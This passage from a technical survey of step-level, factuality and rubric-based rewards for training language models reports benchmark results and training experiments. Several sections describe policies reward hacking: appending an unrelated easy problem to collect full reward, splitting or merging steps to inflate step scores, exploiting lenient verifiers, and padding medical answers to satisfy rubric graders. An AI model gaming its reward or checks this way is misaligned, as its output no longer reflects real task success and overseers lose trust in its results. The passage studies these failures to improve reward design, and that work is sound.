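Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. But the product penalises longer solutions, since 5 steps at 0.97 give 0.86 and 20 give 0.54. The minimum is less sensitive to length but ignores every step except the worst. Using the last score is reasonable if the PRM learned to judge all the steps so far, as in Uesato and colleagues' version. With *Math-Shepherd* labels, using the last score loses the benefit of labelling steps, because there is nothing left to complete after the last step and its label only records whether the final answer was right.

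### How accurate are step verifiers?

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions. The verifier has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. If $a$ is its accuracy on solutions with an error and $b$ its accuracy on correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that approves everything has $b = 100\%$ and $a = 0$, so it scores 0.

When the benchmark appeared in 2024, most PRMs did poorly, especially on hard problems. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K but 21.0 on Omni-MATH. General models simply asked to criticise each step often did better. The table combines scores listed by Rahman and colleagues with more recent ones from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues.

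| Verifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7B | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as a critic | 61.9 |
| *SPARK* PRM, 14B | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B as a critic, no extra training | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on *LeanPRM* | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as a critic | 84.9 |

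Two models trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 and 83.0. The later one writes out its reasoning before it judges, and it scored 74.3 even without PRM800K, so most of the improvement seems to come from better reasoning, not better labels. The human labels still helped, bringing a 4-billion-parameter model within 2 points of Claude Sonnet 5.

What counts as an error also affects the scores. *LeanPRM* treats a true but poorly justified step as wrong, while *ProcessBench* does so only if the gap makes the solution invalid. Training on *LeanPRM* therefore barely helped on *ProcessBench*, but on *LeanPRM*'s own test it raised the share of proofs with every step labelled correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training on PRM800K reached 60.3% there. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on that test, at 80.3%. In one round of testing, Opus 5 and three other commercial models all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs.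 The test's own labels may be wrong for some of these, since Opus 5 often disputed the negative labels.

*PRMBench* (2025) is a finer-grained test derived from PRM800K. It covers simplicity (such as whether a step is redundant), soundness, and sensitivity to details such as a missing condition. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how often verifiers found the first error in its 6,216 cases, which is not the benchmark's usual score. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result at 48.6%, and untrained Qwen3-4B reached 42.5%. A redundant step can be true, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a verifier accepts false statements.

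Finding the first error in a chain is harder than judging steps one at a time. On 100 of Chi and Wang's synthetic chains, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of chains. Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5%. Accumulated mistakes could explain much of this gap, which Chi and Wang take as evidence of a separate ability. To find a first error in step 5, a verifier has to judge all five steps correctly. If it judges each step correctly 86.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will succeed 49% of the time.

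### Training a policy on step verdicts

Rahman and colleagues used their PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The most successful version, PRM-CoT, writes an explanation before its verdict on each step and then judges the whole solution. In the main experiment, only the overall judgement was used as the reward. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for RLVR using the true answers. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but PRM-CoT kept its lead when accuracy was averaged over 16 attempts per problem instead of measured on one, with about 45.2% against 41.4%.

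This is a strong result for a reward without an answer key, but the labels came from Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model than the policy. The PRM without written explanations averaged 44.1%, even though it had scored higher than PRM-CoT on *ProcessBench* (67.5 against 65.7). As with LLM judges, the verifier that scores best on a fixed test isn't always the best one to train with.

The gains also depended on strict format rules. A solution had to contain exactly one marked answer and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. Without these rules, the policy learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem it could solve. In one case, it failed a question about walking speed, added a simple matrix multiplication and received full reward. With both PRMs, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell to nearly zero.

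Rewarding the steps directly created other loopholes. One version of the reward was

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,v$$

where $k$ of $n$ steps pass and $v$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution. A rejected solution with one bad step out of 5 earns 0.32. Splitting the good steps until there are 20 in total raises this to 0.38 without fixing anything. The policy found this trick, and one of its solutions grew from 19 steps to 39 as training went on. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its entire solution into a single step. A rule that zeroed a step's advantage when its verdict conflicted with the solution's overall result did best, with 44.0% on three benchmarks against 41.1% for the overall judgement alone. It too led to step inflation unless the researchers penalised extra steps.

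It also matters whether a step verifier errs towards accepting or rejecting steps. In experiments with an exact checker for comparison, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that policies exploited verifiers that erred towards accepting steps, whereas verifiers that erred towards rejecting them only weakened the training signal. The study recommends auditing how a verifier ranks outputs before training on it, because this audit predicted hacking when reward accuracy did not. The experiments covered only rule-based decisions and models of at most 4 billion parameters, but the results match the earlier finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

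## Does checking each step make factual answers more accurate?

A verifier can find a false step in mathematics by redoing the work, but this rarely works for a factual step. Suppose a model is asked who was president of the host country during the 2010 football World Cup, and it writes: "South Africa hosted the 2010 World Cup. Its president that year was Thabo Mbeki. So the answer is Thabo Mbeki." The conclusion follows from the first two steps, and nothing in the text contradicts the second. But the second step is false because Jacob Zuma took office in 2009, and the verifier has to know this or look it up.

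Step rewards for factual questions need an outside source, such as passages that come with the question, statistics from a large body of text, or pages the policy finds. Some methods instead score each step by how much more likely it makes the known final answer.

### Checking steps against supplied passages

Li and Ng proposed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) as a remedy for the hallucinations that they attribute to outcome rewards. It splits the policy's reasoning into sentences and has a small checking model, HHEM-2.1, compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. Sentence $j$ gets a score $s_j$ of 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for the whole response is

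$$R = a + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $N$ is the number of sentences. GRPO turns this into one advantage, $A$, for the response. FSPO then reverses its sign for some sentences:

$$\hat{A}_j = \begin{cases} -A & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } s_j = -1, \text{ or } A < 0 \text{ and } s_j = 1 \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

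For example, suppose the policy gives two responses to the World Cup question. The first answers "Jacob Zuma" but wrongly adds that South Africa, rather than Spain, won the tournament. The second answers "Thabo Mbeki". Their rewards are 1.33 and 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

| Response | Sentence | Score | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma | South Africa hosted the World Cup | 1 | +1 | +1 |
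| Zuma | South Africa won it | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Zuma | The president was Jacob Zuma | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mbeki | South Africa hosted the World Cup | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Mbeki | The president was Thabo Mbeki | −1 | −1 | −1 |

FSPO penalises the false remark in the correct response and reinforces the true sentence in the wrong one. It would also reinforce any other sentence the passages support, even one unrelated to the question.

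Li and Ng trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using FSPO on 2,000 questions with passages and ordinary GRPO on about 8,000 maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on their two-choice HaluEval-QA test rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, though some of that gain may come from learning how to do the task. A better comparison is GRPO trained on the same data with a reward only for the final answer, which FSPO also beat on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500.

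Later tests of FSPO were less favourable. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared FSPO with plain GRPO on questions that come with documents. Each paper also introduces its own method, and both methods are called FaithRL. The first three rows of the table give Nie and colleagues' results, which measure word overlap with the reference answer. The last two give Gui and colleagues' results, which count correct answers and justified refusals.

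| Model | Untrained | GRPO, final answer only | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 38.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2 | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3 | 80.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 82.8 | 66.0 |

FSPO was more accurate than plain GRPO only on the first model, which plain GRPO had made worse. But on Qwen3-1.7B, the share of answers supported by the documents fell from 90.1% to 81.8% with plain GRPO, while with FSPO it was 90.2%. Both teams tested FSPO as a rival to their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

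### How much does the step check add?

Gui and colleagues' method combines a step check with a new outcome reward, and they tested the two parts separately. The step check applies a response's advantage only to steps that rest on the required evidence if the advantage is positive, and only to the other steps if it is negative. Unlike FSPO, the step check never reinforces a step in a failed response, and a true statement that isn't part of the required evidence is not rewarded.

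The outcome reward depends on how often the model was right and wrong before training. If it answered a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ incorrectly, a correct answer receives a reward of $y_0$, an unnecessary refusal 0 and a wrong answer $-x_0$. For Qwen2.5-7B, these shares were 67.8% and 16.2%, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the model's answer has more than about an 80% chance of being correct.

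| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New outcome reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step check only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the outcome reward. Adding the step check to it removed another 1.5 points of wrong answers and recovered 2.6 points of correct ones. Used alone, the step check lowered correct answers by 5 points. The full method took 13.7% more GPU time than plain GRPO, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. The method needs training questions with labelled evidence, which are scarce outside research datasets.

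Nie and colleagues' results also suggest that step scores are not enough. When their checker finds an unsupported sentence, the policy restarts from the text before it, producing two responses that are identical up to that point. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 62.3 with these restarts. With step scores but no restarts, it scored 54.3, almost the same as with FSPO. The step scores also led the policy to write correct sentences that added nothing, so the researchers had to penalise repetition.

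### Counting how often two names occur together

Running a neural checker on every sentence is slow, and many questions come without passages. CorVer, the method that Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, introduced, uses a count instead. A model with half a billion parameters extracts a subject, a relation and an object from each sentence. CorVer discards the relation and counts the places in English Wikipedia where the main words of the subject and object occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. The count $c$ determines the sentence's reward:

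$$r = \begin{cases} -0.3 & c = 0 \\ -0.1 & 1 \le c \le 4 \\ 0 & 5 \le c \le 19 \\ +0.1 & c \ge 20 \end{cases}$$

Each token in the sentence gets this on top of the rewards for the whole response, which are +2 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong answer or a refusal, and ±1 for format. Two sentences in the same response can therefore have different advantages.

To see whether the count says anything about truth, the researchers checked 700 sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B, using web searches.

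| Count | Share of sentences that were true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24% |
| 1–4 | 53% |
| 5–9 | 70% |
| 10–19 | 73% |
| 20 or more | 81% |

A count of zero is informative because Wikipedia usually mentions two things near each other if they have a notable connection. In one response, the policy made up the name "Philipp Mehldau" for the governor of Pennsylvania in 1975, and the count was zero. A high count is partly a sign that the model had a good chance to learn the fact, since earlier research found that models recall a fact better if its subject and object often occur together in their training text.

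The reward's sign doesn't depend on what the sentence says about the pair. "Jacob Zuma succeeded Cyril Ramaphosa as president" has the order backwards, but the two names must occur together far more than 20 times, so the sentence would earn +0.1, as would the true version. The count doesn't check details outside the pair either. A sentence about the 1975 Stanley Cup final earned +0.1 for the Philadelphia Flyers' victory over the Buffalo Sabres, although it gave the wrong date for the deciding game. Like other checks for support, the count also penalises true facts missing from Wikipedia.

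Fan and colleagues tried two stricter versions with Llama-3.2-3B, and both scored below the original's 62.2% on TriviaQA. The first also searched for the relation and reached 61.4%. True sentences failed this check because Wikipedia may have "was the director of" where the policy wrote "directed". The second used the lowest count among all the pairs in a sentence. Training with it shortened the policy's responses from about 150 tokens to 40, which left fewer pairs to penalise, and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

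### What CorVer adds to an outcome reward

CorVer raised accuracy on all five benchmarks for all six models tested, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show that part of this gain came from rewarding correct final answers.

| Training | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
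| Answer and format rewards | 71.3% | 45.9% | 34.6% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| CorVer | 76.5% | 48.3% | 35.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% |

On average, the answer and format rewards accounted for slightly less than half of CorVer's gain. The rest depended on giving each sentence its own reward. When the researchers averaged each response's sentence rewards into one number, accuracy on TriviaQA was only 72.9%.

This comparison holds the number of training steps fixed, not the computation. A run of 100 steps took 2.5 hours with CorVer and 1.1 hours without the counts, so training with the simpler reward could have run for more than twice as many steps in the same time. Extra steps can raise accuracy, which rose by another 1.6 points when Fan and colleagues extended a CorVer run with Llama-3.2-3B from 100 steps to 200.

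CorVer also beat four methods that use neural checkers or LLM judges in 18 of 20 comparisons, though the conditions were unequal. FSPO used 4 responses per question to CorVer's 16 and updated far fewer parameters. Even so, FSPO's training took 8.4 times as long on average. Fan and colleagues therefore claim that CorVer is practical to run at full scale, not that it is better for the same computation. *KnowRL* used the same number of responses per question and trainable parameters as CorVer, but did not beat the untrained model on any benchmark.

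Fan and colleagues sorted PopQA's questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and found smaller gains on rare subjects than on popular ones. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 5.5 points on the rarest quarter and 7.5 on the most popular, and OLMo-2-13B by 3.7 and 9.0. The counts may have contributed little to the gains on rare subjects, because the answer and format rewards alone gave Llama 5.7 of its 6.4 points across all of PopQA. The researchers don't break down the results of that run by popularity.

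Accuracy can also rise while false answers become more common. Qwen3-8B refused 28.0% of SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts before training and only 3.0% afterwards. Its correct answers rose only from 2.6% to 2.7%, so its wrong answers rose from 69% to 94%. CorVer's answer reward treats a refusal like a mistake, and a penalty of 0.3 for a sentence is too small to make refusing worthwhile. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused more often after training, and its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 94% to 88%.

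### Rewarding a search agent for using its evidence

A search agent writes a thought, sends a query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it answers. VERITAS, from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, judges three links in this chain: whether a query follows from the thought before it, whether a thought makes proper use of the passages just retrieved, and whether the last thought supports the answer. The reward is

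$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + w_1 R_{\text{passages} \to \text{thought}} + w_2 R_{\text{thought} \to \text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly. The researchers left out the link from thought to query, because agents already did well on it.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model checks the link from passages to thoughts by imitating labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its labels matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. A program checks the link from thought to answer by testing whether the thought contains the answer. The weights are small, at 0.05 and 0.02. They start at zero and rise only after the first pass through the training data.

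Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with Search-R1, an agent trained the same way but rewarded only for correct answers. The table shows averages over seven question sets. The VERITAS rows show results with only the first of the two extra rewards, the setting that gave the best accuracy.

| Agent | Correct answers | Thoughts that use the passages properly | Last thought contains the answer |
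|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| VERITAS, extra reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | – |

VERITAS clearly improved the written reasoning, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Three further runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain is probably not luck. It is less clear that better reasoning caused the gain. The agent in the last row used its passages best but was barely more accurate than Search-R1. On the 2Wiki question set, VERITAS raised accuracy by 4.2 points, while the share of thoughts that used the passages properly rose by only 0.5 points.

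Like other checks against a source, the extra rewards don't penalise errors copied from the retrieved pages. Only the answer reward can do that, and it checks only the final answer.

### Rewarding steps that make the right answer likelier

If a question has a reference answer but no passages, the policy's own probabilities can supply step scores. In Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, the policy first sees the question together with its answer and writes several chains of reasoning. P2S keeps the chain that makes the reference answer most probable. When the policy later attempts the question without seeing the answer, P2S scores step $i$ by how much the reasoning so far raises the probability of the rest of that chain:

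$$r_i = \max_t \big[ \ln \pi(s_t \mid q, z_{\le i}) - \ln \pi(s_t \mid q, \text{mask}) \big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $z_{\le i}$ is the reasoning up to step $i$, $s_t$ is the reference chain from point $t$ on, and "mask" means the policy's reasoning is hidden. The last step's score is instead the log-probability of the reference answer. P2S averages the scores, with more weight on later steps, and uses the result only when every sampled answer is wrong and an outcome reward therefore gives no signal.

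This measures how useful a step is, not whether it is true. In the World Cup question, the policy might write that Jacob Zuma was already president when South Africa won the right to host in 2004, when in fact Mbeki was. If that false statement raises the probability of a continuation that names Zuma from 1% to 20%, its reward is ln(20), or about 3.0. The true statement that Spain won the tournament would probably leave that probability unchanged and get no reward. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels have the same weakness. The reference chain does not prevent this, because it may contain false statements too. The policy wrote it with the answer in view, and P2S selects it for leading to that answer.

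Zhong and colleagues tested P2S on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On DROP, which asks questions about a given passage, accuracy was 70.7% with P2S and 68.4% with the same training without step scores. When the reference chain was chosen at random, accuracy fell to 66.2%, so poor step scores were worse than none. On medical questions, which the model had to answer from memory, P2S reached 24.3%, compared with 22.4% for fine-tuning followed by GRPO and 21.8% for the untrained model. These small gains suggest that P2S helps a model use information more than it adds knowledge.

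A model's confidence in its own reasoning is an even weaker guide. In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) had three models answer the same questions several times and picked the response with the highest probability. This was slightly less accurate than picking at random for all three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy was 65.4% rather than 67.2%.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

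Correcting the steps can correct the answer only if the answer depends on them, and often it doesn't seem to. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward was as accurate as the others, but its last thought contained the answer only 15% of the time. In a typical case, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". It must have taken the name from the passages or from memory without writing down how.

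Nie and colleagues found a similar gap in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions about news articles. The articles supported 67.4% of its answers, but they supported every sentence in only 6% of its chains of reasoning. Some of the unsupported sentences were harmless transitions. When the researchers kept only the steps most relevant to the answer, the 6% rose to 39.1%, still well below the 67.4% for answers. Training with plain GRPO made the answers more faithful to the articles but the reasoning less faithful.

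False steps can matter even when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false statements in responses with correct answers, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got 59.5% of them wrong. The researchers picked the hardest of five questions in each case, so the typical error rate is lower. But a false step often reflected a misreading that also led to errors on other questions, and an outcome reward would have reinforced it.

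Li and Ng read 200 responses in which DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong answer to a question that DeepSeek-V3 got right. The most common cause was an error in a reasoning step, which a step check could catch. The second most common was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning, which a check of the steps would have missed.

A stronger way to test whether an answer depends on a step is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. VERITAS's string check can't replace this test, because a policy whose answer is already fixed as "Wilhelm Röntgen" can pass by writing the name in its last thought.

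## Can experts write down in advance what a model should check?

A rubric is written before the policy answers, whereas claim checkers and step checkers look for evidence afterward. For each question, an expert or a model lists what a good answer should contain and avoid, and gives each criterion a weight. An LLM grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Developers can then train on questions with no single right answer, such as requests for medical advice.

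### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations, is the standard example of experts writing criteria in advance. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. One criterion awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria deduct points. GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each criterion, and it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results.

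An answer's score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the most points an answer could earn. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a negative one worth −8. An answer that meets the first two gets 12/15, or 80%. If it also makes the mistake the negative criterion describes, it gets 4/15, or 27%. If it instead makes an equally dangerous mistake that no criterion covers, it still gets 80%.

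Physicians can anticipate some mistakes. Where their rubrics listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the AI Overviews contained such a claim. It is harder to determine how many errors physicians don't anticipate.

### From a benchmark to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as a training signal for Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO as the training algorithm and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. RLVR is a special case of their method where the rubric has one criterion that a program can check.

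Physician-written rubrics are scarce, so models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, and an essential criterion requires that figure. The grader can check this without knowing any medicine, because the criterion supplies the correct answer for that part of a long response.

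In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. For the rubric rows below, the grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
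| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. Expert knowledge still helped, but experts could apparently supply it by writing or approving an answer instead of listing criteria. The test favours rubric training, though, because a policy can learn what HealthBench's physicians usually ask for.

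In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% with or without the criteria about likely mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, and that doing so takes human intuition and expertise.

### One error in an otherwise good answer

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics detect false statements. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were drawn from 13 types, which fall roughly into five groups.

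| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision | Wrong diagnosis, wrong treatment, missed contraindication, under-triage (too little urgency), over-triage (too much) |
| Wrong number | Dosage, threshold |
| False addition | Fabricated evidence, unsupported extra diagnosis |
| Overstatement | Overconfidence, overgeneralisation |
| Something missing | Omitted step, failure to ask for information |

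Not every error type fits every answer. A dosage error, for example, is only possible in an answer that mentions a drug. Two models therefore had to agree that a type applied. A program then checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect the patient's care.

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a clinical pharmacist, read 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or how clinicians manage the patient. Reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses and over-triage, which can mislead a patient without changing the treatment. On the remaining pairs, they agreed 84% of the time.

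The researchers then graded both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric and calculated

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{original scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie})$$

The measure is 1 if the original always scores higher than the corrupted version, and 0.5 if the rubric doesn't distinguish them. HealthBench did best of the three benchmarks but reached only 0.599, which means the original won in just 20 percentage points more pairs than it lost. For example, 35% wins, 50% ties and 15% losses would give 0.6. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, was close to chance.

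Ties were still the most common result when two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, graded about 2,000 of the HealthBench pairs. The errors in these pairs were artificial, so the figures don't show what share of a model's natural mistakes a rubric would miss.

### Why wrong doses slip through

The HealthBench rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. The rubrics often covered under-triage and wrong treatments, presumably because a physician writing a rubric thinks first about urgency and treatment. Dosage and threshold errors were among the hardest to detect, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care.

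Suppose a criterion requires the answer to recommend paracetamol for a headache. An answer that recommends a hundred times the right dose still meets it. To catch this error, the physician would have needed to put the dose in the rubric. To catch similar errors, the rubric would also need every other number an answer might mention, such as the interval between doses or the temperature at which to call a doctor. The bicarbonate rubric includes the dose because the question asks for it, but in most answers the dose is a detail the policy added unasked.

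*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) prompts a model to write medical criteria that are specific, independent and together exhaustive. A rubric might list nearly everything a good answer needs, but it can't list every false statement an answer could add.

A generic criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers every error in principle, but the grader must rely on its own knowledge to apply it, like any LLM judge. Farrow and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.54 for generic criteria and 0.61 for criteria specific to the question. In a separate test with pairs of correct and false answers, they removed the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

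They also tried adding a criterion for each of their error types. With these criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but it had an advantage because the criteria specified what kind of error to look for. It also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

A search-based checker found many of the errors that the rubrics had missed. The researchers ran a simplified version of SAFE, which checks claims by searching for evidence, on 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores. It picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did particularly well on fabricated evidence, doses and extra diagnoses.

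However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. If they were all false alarms, a reward that rejected every answer with a flagged claim would accept only 45% of good answers. It would accept about 10% of corrupted ones, assuming that flags on the inserted error and on the rest of the answer are independent. J, the gap between these rates, would be about 0.35, which is enough for a useful signal on average, but more than half of the good answers would receive no reward.

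### Graders that credit unmet criteria

Rubric rewards can go wrong during training in two ways. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a perfect grader rewards bad answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To measure the first problem, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the policy had newly received credit for were rejected by all three models.

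| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training, most of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave was undeserved. The medical policy trained with it reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

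The graders made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted something related but different. For the bicarbonate criterion, that would mean accepting 150 mEq with no mention of four hours, inferring the dose from advice to correct the acidosis gradually, or accepting any discussion of bicarbonate. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in almost the same proportions.

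The study also describes a warning sign that needs no outside grader. The policy answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and developers measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubrics' criteria. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the three reference models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

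### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Using the better grader did not eliminate the second problem. The three reference models preferred the trained medical policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

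The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and the judges that scored factual correctness were language models. But it is what one would expect from a reward that favours added content and rarely penalises errors.

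*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline on clinical questions. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage, its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. When the prompt was "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physician-agreed criteria that applied, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

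DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than clinicians, assigned both scores. Appropriateness also differs from factual accuracy, because an answer can be entirely true and still make the urgent advice hard to find. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that tests knowledge more directly, accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 62.6%.

The researchers attribute the decline to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Just rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point.

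### Making criteria count together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and an answer meets all of them except the emergency referral. Adding up the criteria gives a reward of 0.8. If the referral is grouped with one other criterion, the answer gets no credit for either, and the reward falls to 0.6. The group scores are still added together, so the policy can make up for some of the loss by meeting criteria in other groups.

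The table compares versions of the reward for Qwen3-4B. The middle three rows use the same criteria, word for word.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

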